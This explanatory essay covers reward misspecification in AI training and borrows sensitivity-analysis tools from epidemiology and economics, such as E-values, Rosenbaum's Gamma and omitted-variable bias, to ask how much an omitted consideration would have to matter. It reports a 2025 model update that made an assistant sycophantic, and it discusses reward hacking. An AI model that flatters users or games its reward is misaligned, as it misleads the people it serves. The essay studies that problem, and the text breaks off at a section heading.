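# How much would a consideration missing from an AI's reward have to matter to overturn its measured benefit?

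## What does a reward leave out, and when does that turn a gain into a loss?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by scoring what it does and adjusting it to raise the scores. Developers use it to make chat assistants' answers more helpful, but the score covers only part of what people care about, so it can rise while something it leaves out gets worse. Researchers discuss this problem under names such as reward misspecification, reward hacking and Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop working once people make it a target. Much of their work examines whether a reward is faulty. One can also ask how much a missing consideration would have to matter to cancel the measured benefit. Statisticians ask the same kind of question about unmeasured causes in medical studies, and call the exercise sensitivity analysis.

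### How developers train on a reward

A policy is the rule by which an AI system chooses its actions. A language model's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a given prompt. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual way of shaping a policy with human judgements. Developers take a model that has learned to predict text and tune it on good example answers to produce the base policy. Annotators then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, since people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. The developers use these choices to fit a reward model, which gives any answer a numerical score.

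The scores are usually fitted on the assumption that an annotator's chance of choosing one answer over another depends only on the gap between the two answers' scores. With a gap of 1, the higher-scored answer has a 73% chance of being chosen, and with a gap of 2, it has an 88% chance. Adding the same number to every score would not change these chances, so only the differences between scores have meaning.

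In the last stage the developers adjust the policy to make high-scoring answers more probable, which yields the trained policy. They rarely maximise the score alone. The standard objective is

average reward − τ × KL divergence from the base policy

where τ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the answers that the trained policy gives, of the logarithm of how much more probable each answer has become. If every answer it gave were twice as probable as before, the divergence would be log 2, about 0.69 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Developers add the penalty because the reward model is imperfect, and a policy that drifts far from its starting point may, as Liu and colleagues explain, exploit the model's weaknesses without any real improvement. The penalty limits the distance travelled. It carries no information about which directions of travel cost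 people something.

The learned score is a proxy reward that stands in for the true objective, which is everything the people concerned care about. An omitted component is any part of the true objective that the proxy does not contain. Timing alone can produce one, because annotators judge an answer when they read it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) points out that the standard pipeline relies on such judgements instead of measuring how an answer performs once somebody acts on it.

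OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes such a gap. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and among other changes added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Its behavioural tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with the user. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and began withdrawing it three days later.

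### The arithmetic of a missing consideration

Write R for the proxy reward, M for the omitted component and w for the weight that M deserves relative to R. If the true objective is V = R + wM, then averages before and after training obey

ΔV = ΔR + w × ΔM

where Δ means the change from base policy to trained policy. The true change is the measured change plus the weight times the movement in whatever the proxy left out. Adding the parts together is an assumption, though a mild one, since one can always define M as the remainder V − R and set w to 1. Keeping the weight and the movement apart is useful because they call for different kinds of evidence. How far M moved is a matter of fact. How much it should count is mostly a matter of values.

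Leaving a consideration out of the reward does harm only if the consideration matters and training makes it worse. Training may leave a very important consideration unchanged, in which case omitting it does no harm. It may also double the number of semicolons in an assistant's answers, which is a large change in something that barely matters. If training improves an omitted consideration, the score understates the benefit.

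When R has risen and M has fallen, the true change reaches zero at the break-even weight

w\* = ΔR ÷ (−ΔM)

An experiment on sycophancy provides numbers for the division. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their past with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers instructed half of the chatbots to treat the user's conduct as justified and the other half to treat it as unjustified. On seven-point scales, people who talked to the approving chatbots rated the answers 0.46 points higher in quality than the other group did, and their willingness to repair the conflict was 0.49 points lower. In a preprint of the same title, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain that the willingness score combines three statements: that one should apologise, do something to make things better,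 and change something about oneself.

If quality ratings were the reward and willingness to repair were the omitted component, the break-even weight would be 0.46 ÷ 0.49, or 0.94. Anyone who values a point of willingness to repair at more than 0.94 of a point of rated quality should count the approving chatbot as worse. Cheng and colleagues do not make this calculation, but the same method gives weights of 0.48 (0.64 ÷ 1.34) and 0.87 (0.90 ÷ 1.04) for their two experiments with written scenarios.

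These figures are rough. Pairing opposite ends of the 95% intervals in the live-chat study gives a range of 0.36 to 3.0, which overstates the uncertainty but shows that the second decimal means little. The study also had no neutral chatbot, so the figures compare approval with disapproval, not a trained policy with a base policy. It is also debatable whether the loss in the live chats is a real loss, because people brought ambiguous conflicts of their own and some may have had little to apologise for. In the written scenarios, a crowd had already judged the person to be in the wrong.

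A shopping experiment gives a far smaller weight. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared an assistant trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that a simulated customer gave after seeing how the purchase turned out. Human shoppers' immediate ratings averaged 3.74 out of 5 for the first assistant and 3.69 for the second. The researchers also scored each outcome: −1 for a product that failed the shopper's stated requirement, 0 for no purchase, and up to 1 for a suitable product at the lowest price. On that scale the first assistant averaged −0.16 and the second 0.43. Dividing the first assistant's 0.05 lead in ratings by its 0.59 deficit in outcomes gives a break-even weight of 0.08, so a shopper who cares even slightly about getting the right product does better with the second assistant. The 0.05 lead could easily be due to chance, given about 100 people in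 each group and the wide spread of their ratings.

A break-even weight also depends on the units of measurement. If the repair scale had run from 0 to 100, the weight would have been many times smaller, even with the same facts. One remedy is to divide the rise in the proxy by the proxy's standard deviation under the base policy, which gives the measured gain, z. Scaling the omitted component the same way leads to a break-even share of the true objective, which does not depend on the choice of scale.

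### An assistant that picks its best-scoring answer

We can follow both movements exactly with best-of-n sampling, in which the assistant draws n answers from the base policy, scores them with its reward model and returns the one with the highest score. With n = 1 this is the base policy, and a larger n raises the reward while moving the policy further away. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the KL divergence from the base policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, a formula that earlier papers had taken to be exact. This upper bound is 0.64 nats for n = 4 and 1.84 nats for n = 16.

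Suppose that the reward model scores how good an answer seems when the user reads it, and that the reward omits the answer's later effect on the user. Somebody describes a quarrel with a friend. The base policy gives one of three answers with equal probability, and the numbers here are invented:

- a curt answer, with score 0 and later effect 0
- a candid answer that brings in the friend's side, with score 1 and later effect +1
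- a flattering answer, with score 2 and later effect −2

With n = 4, the assistant returns the flattering answer if it appears in any of the four draws. The probability that it appears in none is (2/3)⁴, or about 20%, so flattery rises from a third of all replies to about four fifths. Every entry below is calculated the same way.

| Answers drawn (n) | Change in average score | Change in average later effect | Break-even weight |
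|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.44 | −0.44 | 1.00 |
| 4 | +0.79 | −1.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | +1.00 | −1.66 | 0.60 |

The scores have a standard deviation of 0.82 under the base policy, so best-of-4 has a measured gain of 0.97. Its KL divergence is 0.56 nats, a little under the ceiling.

The break-even weight falls as n grows. Drawing two answers mostly removes the curt ones, while drawing more also removes candid answers that were helping the user. For somebody who gives the later effect a weight of 0.8, best-of-2 is a small improvement (+0.09) and best-of-4 a small loss (−0.08), although the score rises in both cases. With a real assistant, the developer can measure the change in score, but nobody has data on the later effect, so the break-even weight can't be calculated.

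### What happens under unlimited optimisation

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked where this kind of decline ends if the optimisation never stops. In their model the world has L attributes, and a person's utility rises with each of them. The designer gives a machine a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J is less than L. The model's result depends mainly on two assumptions. The attributes all draw on shared resources, so at the limit more of one means less of another, and the machine raises the proxy to its highest attainable value. Each attribute also has a minimum value.

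Under these assumptions, if the process settles, every unnamed attribute ends at its floor. Suppose an unnamed attribute were still above its floor in the final state. The machine could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on a named attribute. This would raise the proxy, so the state could not have been final. The argument requires only that the unnamed attribute use resources that could raise the proxy, not that the machine work against that attribute.

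Their example is a system that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero (the starting values are chosen here for easy arithmetic). Utility is then 16. As the system raises the proxy, it can pass through a state with all four attributes at 5, where utility reaches its maximum of 20. It ends with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, for a utility of 14.1. The proxy has risen by 12.1 and the omitted part has fallen by 14, so the break-even weight, at which the loss would cancel the gain, is 0.87. The actual weight is 1, so the result is a net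 loss, even though utility rose at first.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that attributes falling to their floors need not mean disaster, since the floors may be tolerable. Their main theorem gives the exact condition for a guaranteed loss of any size. The condition is that, for every level of utility, however low, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. Loosely, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad. Optimizing any incomplete proxy then drives utility down to any chosen level, provided that an attribute it omits has a low enough floor. The condition holds, for instance, when the utility each attribute adds per unit of resources shrinks steadily towards zero.

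This result carries over only partly to an assistant. Some trade-offs are real, because an answer has limited room and flattery crowds out candour. But a correct answer can please the user today and still serve them next month, in which case the omitted component rises with the score. Developers also limit optimisation, for example by penalising divergence from the starting model or by picking the best of only 16 answers. The theorem describes what happens when optimisation continues without limit, and gives no figure for the loss after a set amount of training. It also depends heavily on its assumptions. The same paper shows that if the machine could hold every attribute missing from a suitably chosen proxy at its starting value, each gain in the proxy would be an equal gain in utility. The paper notes that this is hard to arrange for a large and unknown set of attributes.

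### Why no interesting proxy is safe against every change

A careful designer might be able to find an incomplete reward that never misleads. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) makes this idea precise. It defines a proxy and a true reward as hackable if switching from some policy to another would raise the average proxy reward but lower the average true reward, and as unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

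Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth twice as much. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, as long as the robot follows a fixed plan. Omitting rooms does no harm here as long as the omitted rooms together are worth no more than any single room the proxy includes.

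This arrangement fails when robots can act randomly. Suppose one robot always cleans only the kitchen, for a proxy reward of 0 and a true reward of 1. Another cleans only the attic on half of its runs and does nothing on the rest, so it averages 0.5 on both rewards. Replacing the first robot with the second raises the proxy reward by 0.5 but lowers the true reward by 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies that may act at random, two rewards are unhackable (no change of policy raises one and lowers the other) only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's average reward is a weighted sum, with weights that record how often the policy takes each action in each situation. Two such sums that rank policies differently increase in different directions, so when policies can vary freely, some small change always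 raises one and lowers the other. Looking only at policies that already do well on the proxy does not help, because they too have room to vary. For finite lists of policies, other unhackable pairs always exist, but a language model assigns probabilities to its answers, and training shifts those probabilities by degrees.

Skalse and colleagues count a reward as hackable if it ranks even one pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward, however contrived the pair, and they call this definition arguably too strict. They add that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked, because training may never come near the harmful change in policy. They suggest that later work could ignore reversals below some size, or weight them by how likely training is to encounter them.

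Practically no reward that a developer could write or learn is therefore safe against every possible omission, so a developer learns little about a particular trained model from its failing that test. It is more useful to ask how strong an omission would have to be to cancel the model's gain, because the answer can differ from one model to the next. A model is in a better position if only an enormous omitted component would cancel its gain than if a slight one would. To find that threshold without having measured the omitted component, the developer needs a limit on how far the component could have moved, and must work out that limit from only the two policies and their scores.

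## How do statisticians ask how strong an unmeasured factor would have to be?

Epidemiologists study habits and treatments that nobody assigned at random, so they often have to set limits on the influence of factors they never measured. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) discusses a study in which babies fed only on formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as babies fed only on breast milk. Formula may be the cause. But if mothers who smoke breastfeed less, and smoke harms babies' lungs, formula-fed babies would die more often even if formula were harmless. Smoking would then be a confounder, a factor related to both the treatment and the outcome that creates or distorts the association between them.

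Researchers can adjust for a confounder they have recorded by comparing like with like, such as smokers' babies only with other smokers' babies. The study adjusted in this way for family income, mothers' education and several other differences, but not for smoking. A large randomised experiment would have spread even the unrecorded factors roughly evenly across the two groups. Without such an experiment, researchers can still calculate how strong an unrecorded factor would have to be to account for the result.

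### A hidden cause of lung cancer

The best-known calculation of this kind concerns cigarettes. By the late 1950s, several studies had found far more lung cancer among smokers than non-smokers. The statistician Ronald Fisher suggested that a gene might both incline people to smoke and give them cancer, in which case smoking itself could be harmless. Researchers could not test this by randomly assigning people to smoke for decades.

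In 1959 Cornfield, Haenszel and colleagues, in *Smoking and lung cancer*, worked out what an unmeasured factor would have to be like to explain the link between smoking and lung cancer. *Cornfield on cigarette smoking and lung cancer and how to assess causality* (Zwahlen, 2009) reports that smokers had about nine times the risk of non-smokers, and heavy smokers about 60 times.

The argument takes only a few lines of algebra. Suppose that smoking does nothing, and that some factor X multiplies the risk of lung cancer by g. A share p of smokers have X, and a smaller share q of non-smokers. If the risk without X is one unit, smokers have an average risk of 1 + (g − 1)p and non-smokers one of 1 + (g − 1)q. The apparent risk ratio is therefore

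[1 + (g − 1)p] ÷ [1 + (g − 1)q]

This fraction stays below p ÷ q however large g becomes, so X must be at least nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to produce a ratio of nine. If 10% of non-smokers had X, at least 90% of smokers would need it. If 12% of non-smokers had it, even all smokers having it would not be enough. The ratio of 60 for heavy smokers rules out any X that more than one non-smoker in 60 has. The fraction also stays below g, so X would have to multiply the risk of cancer by at least nine.

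No one had proposed a factor that met these conditions, and Cornfield and colleagues thought the odds of finding one were very small. Leppälä (2023), in *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios*, credits them with dealing Fisher's hypothesis a "deathblow". Zwahlen is more cautious, noting that they could not refute every counter-argument and that their case also drew on animal experiments, agreement between different kinds of study, and the rise in risk with heavier smoking. The algebra gives the conditions X would have to meet, but it can't rule out that X exists.

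Fisher turned out to be partly right. *Stochastic Sensitivity Analysis for Matched Observational Studies* (Lin, Fogarty and Xu, 2026) describes later genetic research that ties variants in one region of chromosome 15 to both smoking and lung cancer. But carrying one copy of a risk variant is associated with only about 30% higher odds of the disease. Since the apparent ratio can't exceed g, a factor of that strength could produce a ratio of at most about 1.3, even if every smoker and no non-smoker carried it.

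### The E-value

Cornfield's conditions set a minimum for each of X's two associations separately. A factor that only just meets both still falls well short of explaining the result. Ding and VanderWeele (2015), in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions*, derived the exact joint requirement. Let a be the number of times more common X is among smokers, so that q = p ÷ a. For given values of a and g, the apparent ratio is largest when every smoker has X. Putting p = 1 and q = 1 ÷ a into the fraction above gives

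B = (a × g) ÷ (a + g − 1)

B is the largest risk ratio that a factor with these two strengths could create when the treatment has no effect. If there is an effect, dividing the observed ratio by B gives the lowest possible true ratio. Ding and VanderWeele proved that the formula holds for any number of hidden factors acting together, whether or not they interact with the treatment. With several factors or several levels, a and g stand for the largest ratios between any two levels.

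In the breastfeeding study, if smoking quadruples a baby's risk of dying and is twice as common among mothers who don't breastfeed, then B is 8 ÷ 5, or 1.6, and the observed ratio of 3.9 falls to no less than 2.4. For smoking and lung cancer, Ding and VanderWeele use a study of 187,783 men in which the risk ratio was 10.73. A factor that was 10.73 times as common among smokers and multiplied the risk by 10.73 would satisfy both of Cornfield's conditions. But its B is only 5.63, so smoking would still multiply the risk by at least 1.91.

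VanderWeele and Ding turn this formula into a single number, the E-value, by assuming that the hidden factor is equally strong on both sides. Setting a and g both equal to E, and B equal to the observed risk ratio RR, gives E² ÷ (2E − 1) = RR. This is a quadratic equation, E² − 2RR × E + RR = 0, and the relevant solution is

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, the E-value is 2 + √2, or about 3.4. A hidden factor could explain away a doubling of risk if it were 3.4 times as common in the treated group and multiplied the risk by 3.4. If both associations were weaker than that, it could not. The smoking ratio of 10.73 has an E-value of about 20.9. To allow for chance, researchers can apply the formula to the end of the 95% confidence interval nearest to 1. For smoking, that end is 8.02, which has an E-value of 15.5.

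A factor that is weaker on one side can compensate by being stronger on the other, but only to a point. The table, calculated from Ding and VanderWeele's formula, gives the risk multiplication a factor would need to explain away each of the two ratios.

| How many times as common among the exposed | Needed to explain a ratio of 2 | Needed to explain a ratio of 10.73 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.0 | impossible |
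| 5 | 2.7 | impossible |
| 12 | 2.2 | 93 |
| 21 | 2.1 | 20.9 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 11.9 |

The E-value measures something different from statistical significance. VanderWeele and Ding compare two findings about breastfeeding. In one, the risk of childhood leukaemia was 0.80 times as high with breastfeeding as without it, with a p-value below 0.001. In the other, the odds of ovarian cancer were 0.5 times as high for mothers who had breastfed for 6 to 12 months, with a p-value of 0.006. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real association.) The E-value for a protective effect uses the inverted ratio, which is 1.25 for leukaemia and 2 for ovarian cancer. This gives E-values of 1.8 and 3.4. Chance is the less likely explanation for the leukaemia result, but a fairly weak confounder could account for it. More data would lower its p-value further and leave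 its E-value about the same.

How reassuring an E-value is also depends on which factors the researchers adjusted for. An E-value of 2.5 is more reassuring after adjustment for income, education, occupation and wealth than after adjustment for a college degree alone, because the hidden factor must have effects beyond those of the factors already adjusted for. The formula also describes a worst case, so a factor at the threshold could explain the association away but need not do so, and a rare factor would usually distort it less. VanderWeele and Ding propose no cut-off for a good E-value, but they want every observational study of causes to report an E-value or use another sensitivity analysis. Other researchers dispute this proposal.

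Some researchers also estimate the probability that a hidden factor could explain a result. *The impossible confounder* (2025) does this for a COVID-19 vaccine study in which vaccinated people had 0.08 times the risk of unvaccinated people, assuming a range of possible values for each of the two strengths. Even when the ranges allowed the factor to be up to 20 times as common among the vaccinated and to cut the risk by up to 99.9%, the probability that it could explain the result was 3.9%. That figure depends on how likely the analysts assumed each value to be, which the vaccine data can't check. The E-value doesn't require this assumption, because readers judge for themselves which strengths are plausible.

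### Rosenbaum's Gamma for matched pairs

The statistician Paul Rosenbaum developed a method that sets a limit only on the link between the hidden factor and the treatment. It suits studies that compare people in pairs. Lin and colleagues use the example of a 1964 study that matched 36,975 men who did not smoke with men of similar background who smoked at least 20 cigarettes a day. In 122 pairs, exactly one man died of lung cancer, and in 110 of those pairs the smoker was the one who died.

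If smoking had no effect and the men in each pair were equally likely to smoke, the man who died would be the smoker in about half of the pairs, or 61. A result as high as 110 would be next to impossible. Rosenbaum's parameter Γ (gamma) loosens the assumption that the two men were equally likely to smoke. It allows a hidden factor to make one man's odds of smoking (the chance that he smokes divided by the chance that he doesn't) up to Γ times the odds of the man matched with him. In the worst case, the man who died always had odds Γ times as high, and the probability that he was the smoker is Γ ÷ (1 + Γ).

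With Γ = 5 that probability is 5/6, and the expected number of smokers among the dead rises to about 102. *Protocols for Observational Studies* (2024) gives the worst-case p-value as 0.03, which is still significant at the usual 5% level. With Γ = 6 the expected number is about 105 and the p-value is 0.10. Lin and colleagues report that the result loses significance at a Γ of about 5.6. The threshold is this low because it allows for chance. For the expected number itself to be 110, Γ would have to be 110 ÷ 12, or about 9.2.

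A Γ of 5.6 may look much less impressive than an E-value of 20.9 for the same habit and the same disease, but the two scales aren't comparable. The E-value assumes that the hidden factor has a limited effect on the outcome, while Γ on its own assumes no limit at all. In the worst case, all 122 of the men who died carried the factor and none of their partners did. *Protocols for Observational Studies* gives a formula that restores the missing half. If the factor multiplies the odds of smoking by Λ and the odds of dying of lung cancer by Δ, then

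Γ = (ΛΔ + 1) ÷ (Λ + Δ)

A factor that multiplied both odds by 9.9 would correspond to a Γ of only 5. As Δ grows without limit, Γ approaches Λ, so a quoted value of Γ describes a hidden factor that predicts the outcome almost perfectly.

Lin and colleagues relax the worst case differently, by assuming that each person's chance of carrying the factor, given what happened to them, was between 10% and 90%. This raises the threshold for the smoking study from 5.6 to 14.5. Much of the apparent fragility came from requiring the factor to match the deaths in every pair, which no known gene comes close to doing. A related method, the marginal sensitivity model, limits how far a hidden factor can shift each person's odds of treatment and does not need pairs.

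### Leaving a variable out of a regression

*A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) points out that Cornfield's approach works best for yes-or-no outcomes and risk ratios. Many outcomes are quantities, such as incomes, test scores and ratings. For these, VanderWeele and Ding offer a rough conversion, which divides the difference between the groups by the outcome's standard deviation to get d, then treats e^(0.91d) as a risk ratio. A difference of 0.42 standard deviations becomes a ratio of 1.46, with an E-value of 2.3. But the conversion relies on two successive approximations. Economists and political scientists usually work with regressions, where the effect of an omitted factor has an exact formula.

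Suppose that the outcome Y depends on a treatment D and a hidden factor Z:

Y = τD + γZ + noise

Here τ is the effect that the researcher wants to know, and γ is the difference in the outcome that goes with one more unit of Z. The hidden factor may also differ between treated and untreated people. Write this as Z = δD + remainder, where δ is the average difference in Z per unit of treatment and the remainder is uncorrelated with D. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

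Y = (τ + γδ)D + (γ × remainder + noise)

A researcher who has no data on Z and regresses Y on D alone will therefore get τ + γδ. The bias is γδ, where γ is the factor's impact on the outcome and δ is its imbalance between the groups. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, call this "impact times its imbalance" and warn that the impact need not be causal, since Z may accompany whatever changes the outcome. If the regression includes recorded variables, the formula holds for the parts of Y, D and Z that those variables don't explain. The bias has the same form as w × ΔM, the weight of a missing consideration times how much it changes.

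Cinelli and Hazlett's example comes from a survey of refugees from Darfur, the region of Sudan where government forces and an allied militia attacked civilians in 2003 and 2004. Refugees injured in the attacks scored 0.097 higher on an index of support for peace, which runs from 0 to 1, than uninjured refugees of the same village, gender and other recorded characteristics. A critic might object that bombs hit village centres more often, and that people living there held different views. If the injured were 25 percentage points more likely to have lived in the centre, living there would have to be associated with a score about 0.39 higher (0.097 ÷ 0.25) to account for all of the 0.097. Cinelli and Hazlett find a difference that large hard to believe, because the villages were small and fairly uniform.

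The calculation is easy when the hidden factor is a yes-or-no matter like living in the centre. It is much harder with something like political attitudes, which have no natural unit, because the required impact, like a break-even weight, depends on the scale of measurement. Cinelli and Hazlett therefore replace both quantities with shares of variance, known as partial R² values. Let r_Y be the share of the outcome's remaining variance that the hidden factor explains, once the treatment and the recorded variables have explained what they can. Let r_D be the share of the treatment's variance that the factor explains beyond the recorded variables. The size of the bias is then

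|bias| = standard error × √(df × r_Y × r_D ÷ (1 − r_D))

where df is the regression's degrees of freedom, roughly the number of observations minus the number of coefficients. The term 1 − r_D appears because a factor that closely tracks the treatment has little variation of its own. To explain a given share of the outcome with the little that remains, it must have a larger impact per unit.

An estimate equals its t-value times its standard error, so the bias cancels the estimate when the square root equals t. Dividing both sides by √df turns this into a condition on f = t ÷ √df, a measure of how much of the outcome the treatment explains. If the hidden factor explains the same share r of both the treatment and the outcome, the condition becomes f = r ÷ √(1 − r), or r² + f²r − f² = 0. The positive solution is what Cinelli and Hazlett call the robustness value:

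RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

In the Darfur regression, t is about 4.18 and there are 783 degrees of freedom, so f is about 0.149 and the robustness value is about 13.9%. Hidden factors could reduce the estimate to zero if they explained 13.9% of the remaining variance in both injury and attitudes, but not if they explained less than that of each. Explaining 7.6% of each would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant at the 5% level. Cinelli and Hazlett also consider an extreme case in which hidden factors explain all the remaining variance in attitudes. Those factors would need to explain only 2.2% of the remaining variance in injury to reduce the estimate to zero.

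The method was designed partly so that anyone could compute these figures from a published table of results. Cinelli and Hazlett found 64 papers in three leading political science journals in 2017 that drew causal conclusions without a randomised experiment, and only four of them included a formal sensitivity analysis. The calculation is exact for one hidden factor with a straight-line effect. For several hidden factors acting together, even in curved or interacting ways, it if anything overstates the danger, because they can be combined into one factor whose association with the treatment is no stronger than theirs as a group.

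Whether 13.9% is a lot depends on the subject. Researchers often judge this by benchmarking, which means comparing the hypothetical factor with one they measured, such as gender in Darfur. The guide to *sensemakr*, software for this analysis, stresses that the analysis can't show whether a factor of that strength exists.

### Why the bias is limited by a product

The regression formula assumes that the treatment adds the same amount to everyone's outcome. *Long Story Short* (Chernozhukov, Cinelli and colleagues, 2021) extends it to a wide class of averages, including the average of treatment effects that vary from person to person and the average effects of policies that change the make-up of a population. The bound keeps the same form, and machine learning can supply the predictions it uses.

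The derivation starts by writing an average effect as an average of predicted outcomes multiplied by weights. In an experiment that treats half of the participants, the weight is +2 for each treated person and −2 for each untreated one, and the average of outcome times weight is the difference between the two group means. Without randomisation, a treated person's weight is one divided by that person's probability of treatment. A treated person who was unlikely to be treated therefore counts for more, because they stand in for similar people who were not treated. An untreated person's weight is minus one divided by their probability of not being treated.

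A hidden factor can spoil both ingredients. If researchers could observe it, their prediction for each person would change by some correction u, and the weight by some correction v. The true effect is thus the average of

(prediction + u) × (weight + v)

Multiplying out gives four terms. Prediction × weight averages to the researchers' existing estimate. The two mixed terms, prediction × v and u × weight, average to zero, because each correction contains only what the recorded variables can't predict and so is uncorrelated with anything computed from them. The average of the remaining term, u × v, equals the bias, apart from its sign.

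The average of a product can't exceed the product of the typical sizes, a rule known as the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. In squared form, the squared bias is at most the average of u² times the average of v². Chernozhukov and colleagues then split each average into a part that the data reveal and a part that they don't:

bias² ≤ (σ² × ν²) × (C_Y² × C_D²)

Researchers can estimate both scale terms, σ² and ν². The term σ² is the variance in the outcome that the recorded variables and the treatment leave unexplained, and ν² is the average squared weight. Researchers have to make assumptions about the two strength parameters, C_Y² and C_D². C_Y² is the share of σ² that the hidden factor would explain, and C_D² is the proportion by which including the factor would raise the average squared weight. In the regression case, C_D² equals r_D ÷ (1 − r_D), and the bound reduces to Cinelli and Hazlett's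 formula.

Because the two strengths are multiplied, a factor needs both to cause bias. If it strongly affects the outcome but has no bearing on who gets the treatment, C_D² is zero and there is no bias. Even two large strengths may cause little bias if the factor shifts outcomes for one set of people and treatment for another, because u and v then hardly overlap. Chernozhukov and colleagues call the correlation between the two corrections the degree of adversity. The bound sets it to 1, the worst case. They show that such a factor can always exist, so tightening the bound requires further assumptions.

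One of their examples concerns 401(k) plans, which are American retirement savings plans offered by employers. Eligibility is associated with $9,051 more in financial assets, after adjusting for recorded differences between workers. But firms that offer plans may also differ in ways the data don't record. The square root of the product of the two scale terms is about $118,000. If unrecorded characteristics explained 4% of the remaining variance in assets and 3% of the remaining variance in eligibility, the bias would be at most $4,153, and the true effect would lie between $4,898 and $13,204. By the robustness-value formula, both shares would have to reach about 7.4% for the range to include zero.

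### The strength that reverses an effect

Masten and Poirier (2023) show in *The Effect of Omitted Variables on the Sign of Regression Coefficients* that a hidden factor strong enough to reverse an effect need not be stronger than one that only reduces it to zero. They distinguish the explain-away breakdown point, the smallest value of the sensitivity parameter at which an effect of exactly zero is consistent with the data, from the sign-change breakdown point, the smallest value at which an effect of the opposite sign is.

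The strength needed to reverse an effect can be smaller than the strength needed to bring it to zero, because the corrected effect can jump from positive to negative without passing through zero. In an invented example, a hidden factor of strength r changes an estimate of 1 to (1 − r/10) ÷ (1 − 2r). As r rises towards 0.5, the corrected effect grows without limit. Just past 0.5 the denominator turns negative, and at r = 0.6 the effect is −4.7. The effect equals zero only at r = 10. A researcher who reported 10 as the breaking point would overstate how strong a hidden factor must be to overturn the finding, since one barely stronger than 0.5 could reverse it.

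Masten and Poirier found the same behaviour in Emily Oster's delta, a measure that economists use widely. Delta is the ratio of selection on unobserved factors to selection on observed ones. In a study of social capital and the rise of the Nazi party, delta had to be 32 in absolute value to make the effect exactly zero, which makes the result look extremely robust. But a delta of 0.586 was enough to allow a negative effect about as large as the original positive estimate. This can happen because the possible effects for a given delta are the solutions of a cubic equation, which can have up to three, and one of them can be negative at a much smaller delta than is needed to make any solution zero.

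Economists commonly treat a result as robust if its delta is above 1. Masten and Poirier proved that the delta needed to change a result's sign never exceeds 1 unless one also limits how large the bias may be. Without such a limit, no result's sign would count as robust by that standard. This is a serious problem for published work, since 23 papers in the five leading economics journals formally reported results from Oster's method between 2019 and 2021.

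The two breakdown points are the same when the sensitivity parameter is an upper limit on the factor's strength and the possible effects form an unbroken range that widens as the limit rises. The bound of Chernozhukov and colleagues is one example, since it allows every effect within a certain distance of the estimate. As the limit rises, the range reaches zero before any negative value, so the strength at which the effect could be zero is also the strength beyond which it could be negative. A developer who wants to know when a measured gain could actually be a loss needs a parameter of this kind. With other parameters, the strength needed to make the gain exactly zero might be far above the strength at which a loss becomes possible.

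## Which problem in medicine and economics does a missing objective most resemble?

A missing objective is like the patient's health in a drug trial that records only a laboratory marker. This is a closer match than confounding, because researchers can remove confounding by assigning treatments at random, and random assignment doesn't correct for a missing objective. The two can be confused because a missing objective enters the arithmetic in the same way as a variable left out of a regression, which makes it seem natural to quote an E-value for it.

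### What random assignment fixes

Suppose a developer randomly assigns many users to either the base policy or the trained policy. If the trained policy earns a higher average reward, hidden differences between the two groups can't plausibly explain the gain, and a larger experiment will estimate the gain more precisely.

The experiment still measures only the reward. If the reward omits an answer's later effect on the user, a trial with a million users gives no more information about that effect than a trial with a hundred. In the breastfeeding study, the researchers recorded the outcome that mattered, whether babies died, and the doubt was about the comparison between the groups. In reward training, the comparison can be sound while the measured outcome is incomplete.

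The order of events also differs. A mother's smoking habit usually comes before she decides how to feed her baby, so a statistician wants to remove its influence. But if a trained policy makes users more dependent on it, that dependence is a result of the policy and should be counted in the total.

| In a study of a treatment | In reward training | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Switch from base policy to trained policy | The developer controls the switch and can randomise it |
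| Outcome | True objective | The developer records only the proxy reward |
| Unmeasured confounder | Omitted component | The component is a consequence of the policy |
| Confounder's imbalance between groups | Movement of the omitted component | Randomisation doesn't remove it |
| Confounder's impact on the outcome | Weight of the omitted component | The weight is mostly a matter of values |
| Overlap: every kind of patient could have received either treatment | Overlap: whatever the trained policy does, the base policy also does with some probability | Best-of-n sampling guarantees it, but other training can make common an answer that the base policy almost never gave |

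Ordinary confounding can still enter earlier, through the human feedback that developers use to fit the reward model. But once the reward is fixed, a developer who uses it to compare two policies has a measurement problem that medical statisticians have studied for decades.

### When a better marker means a worse patient

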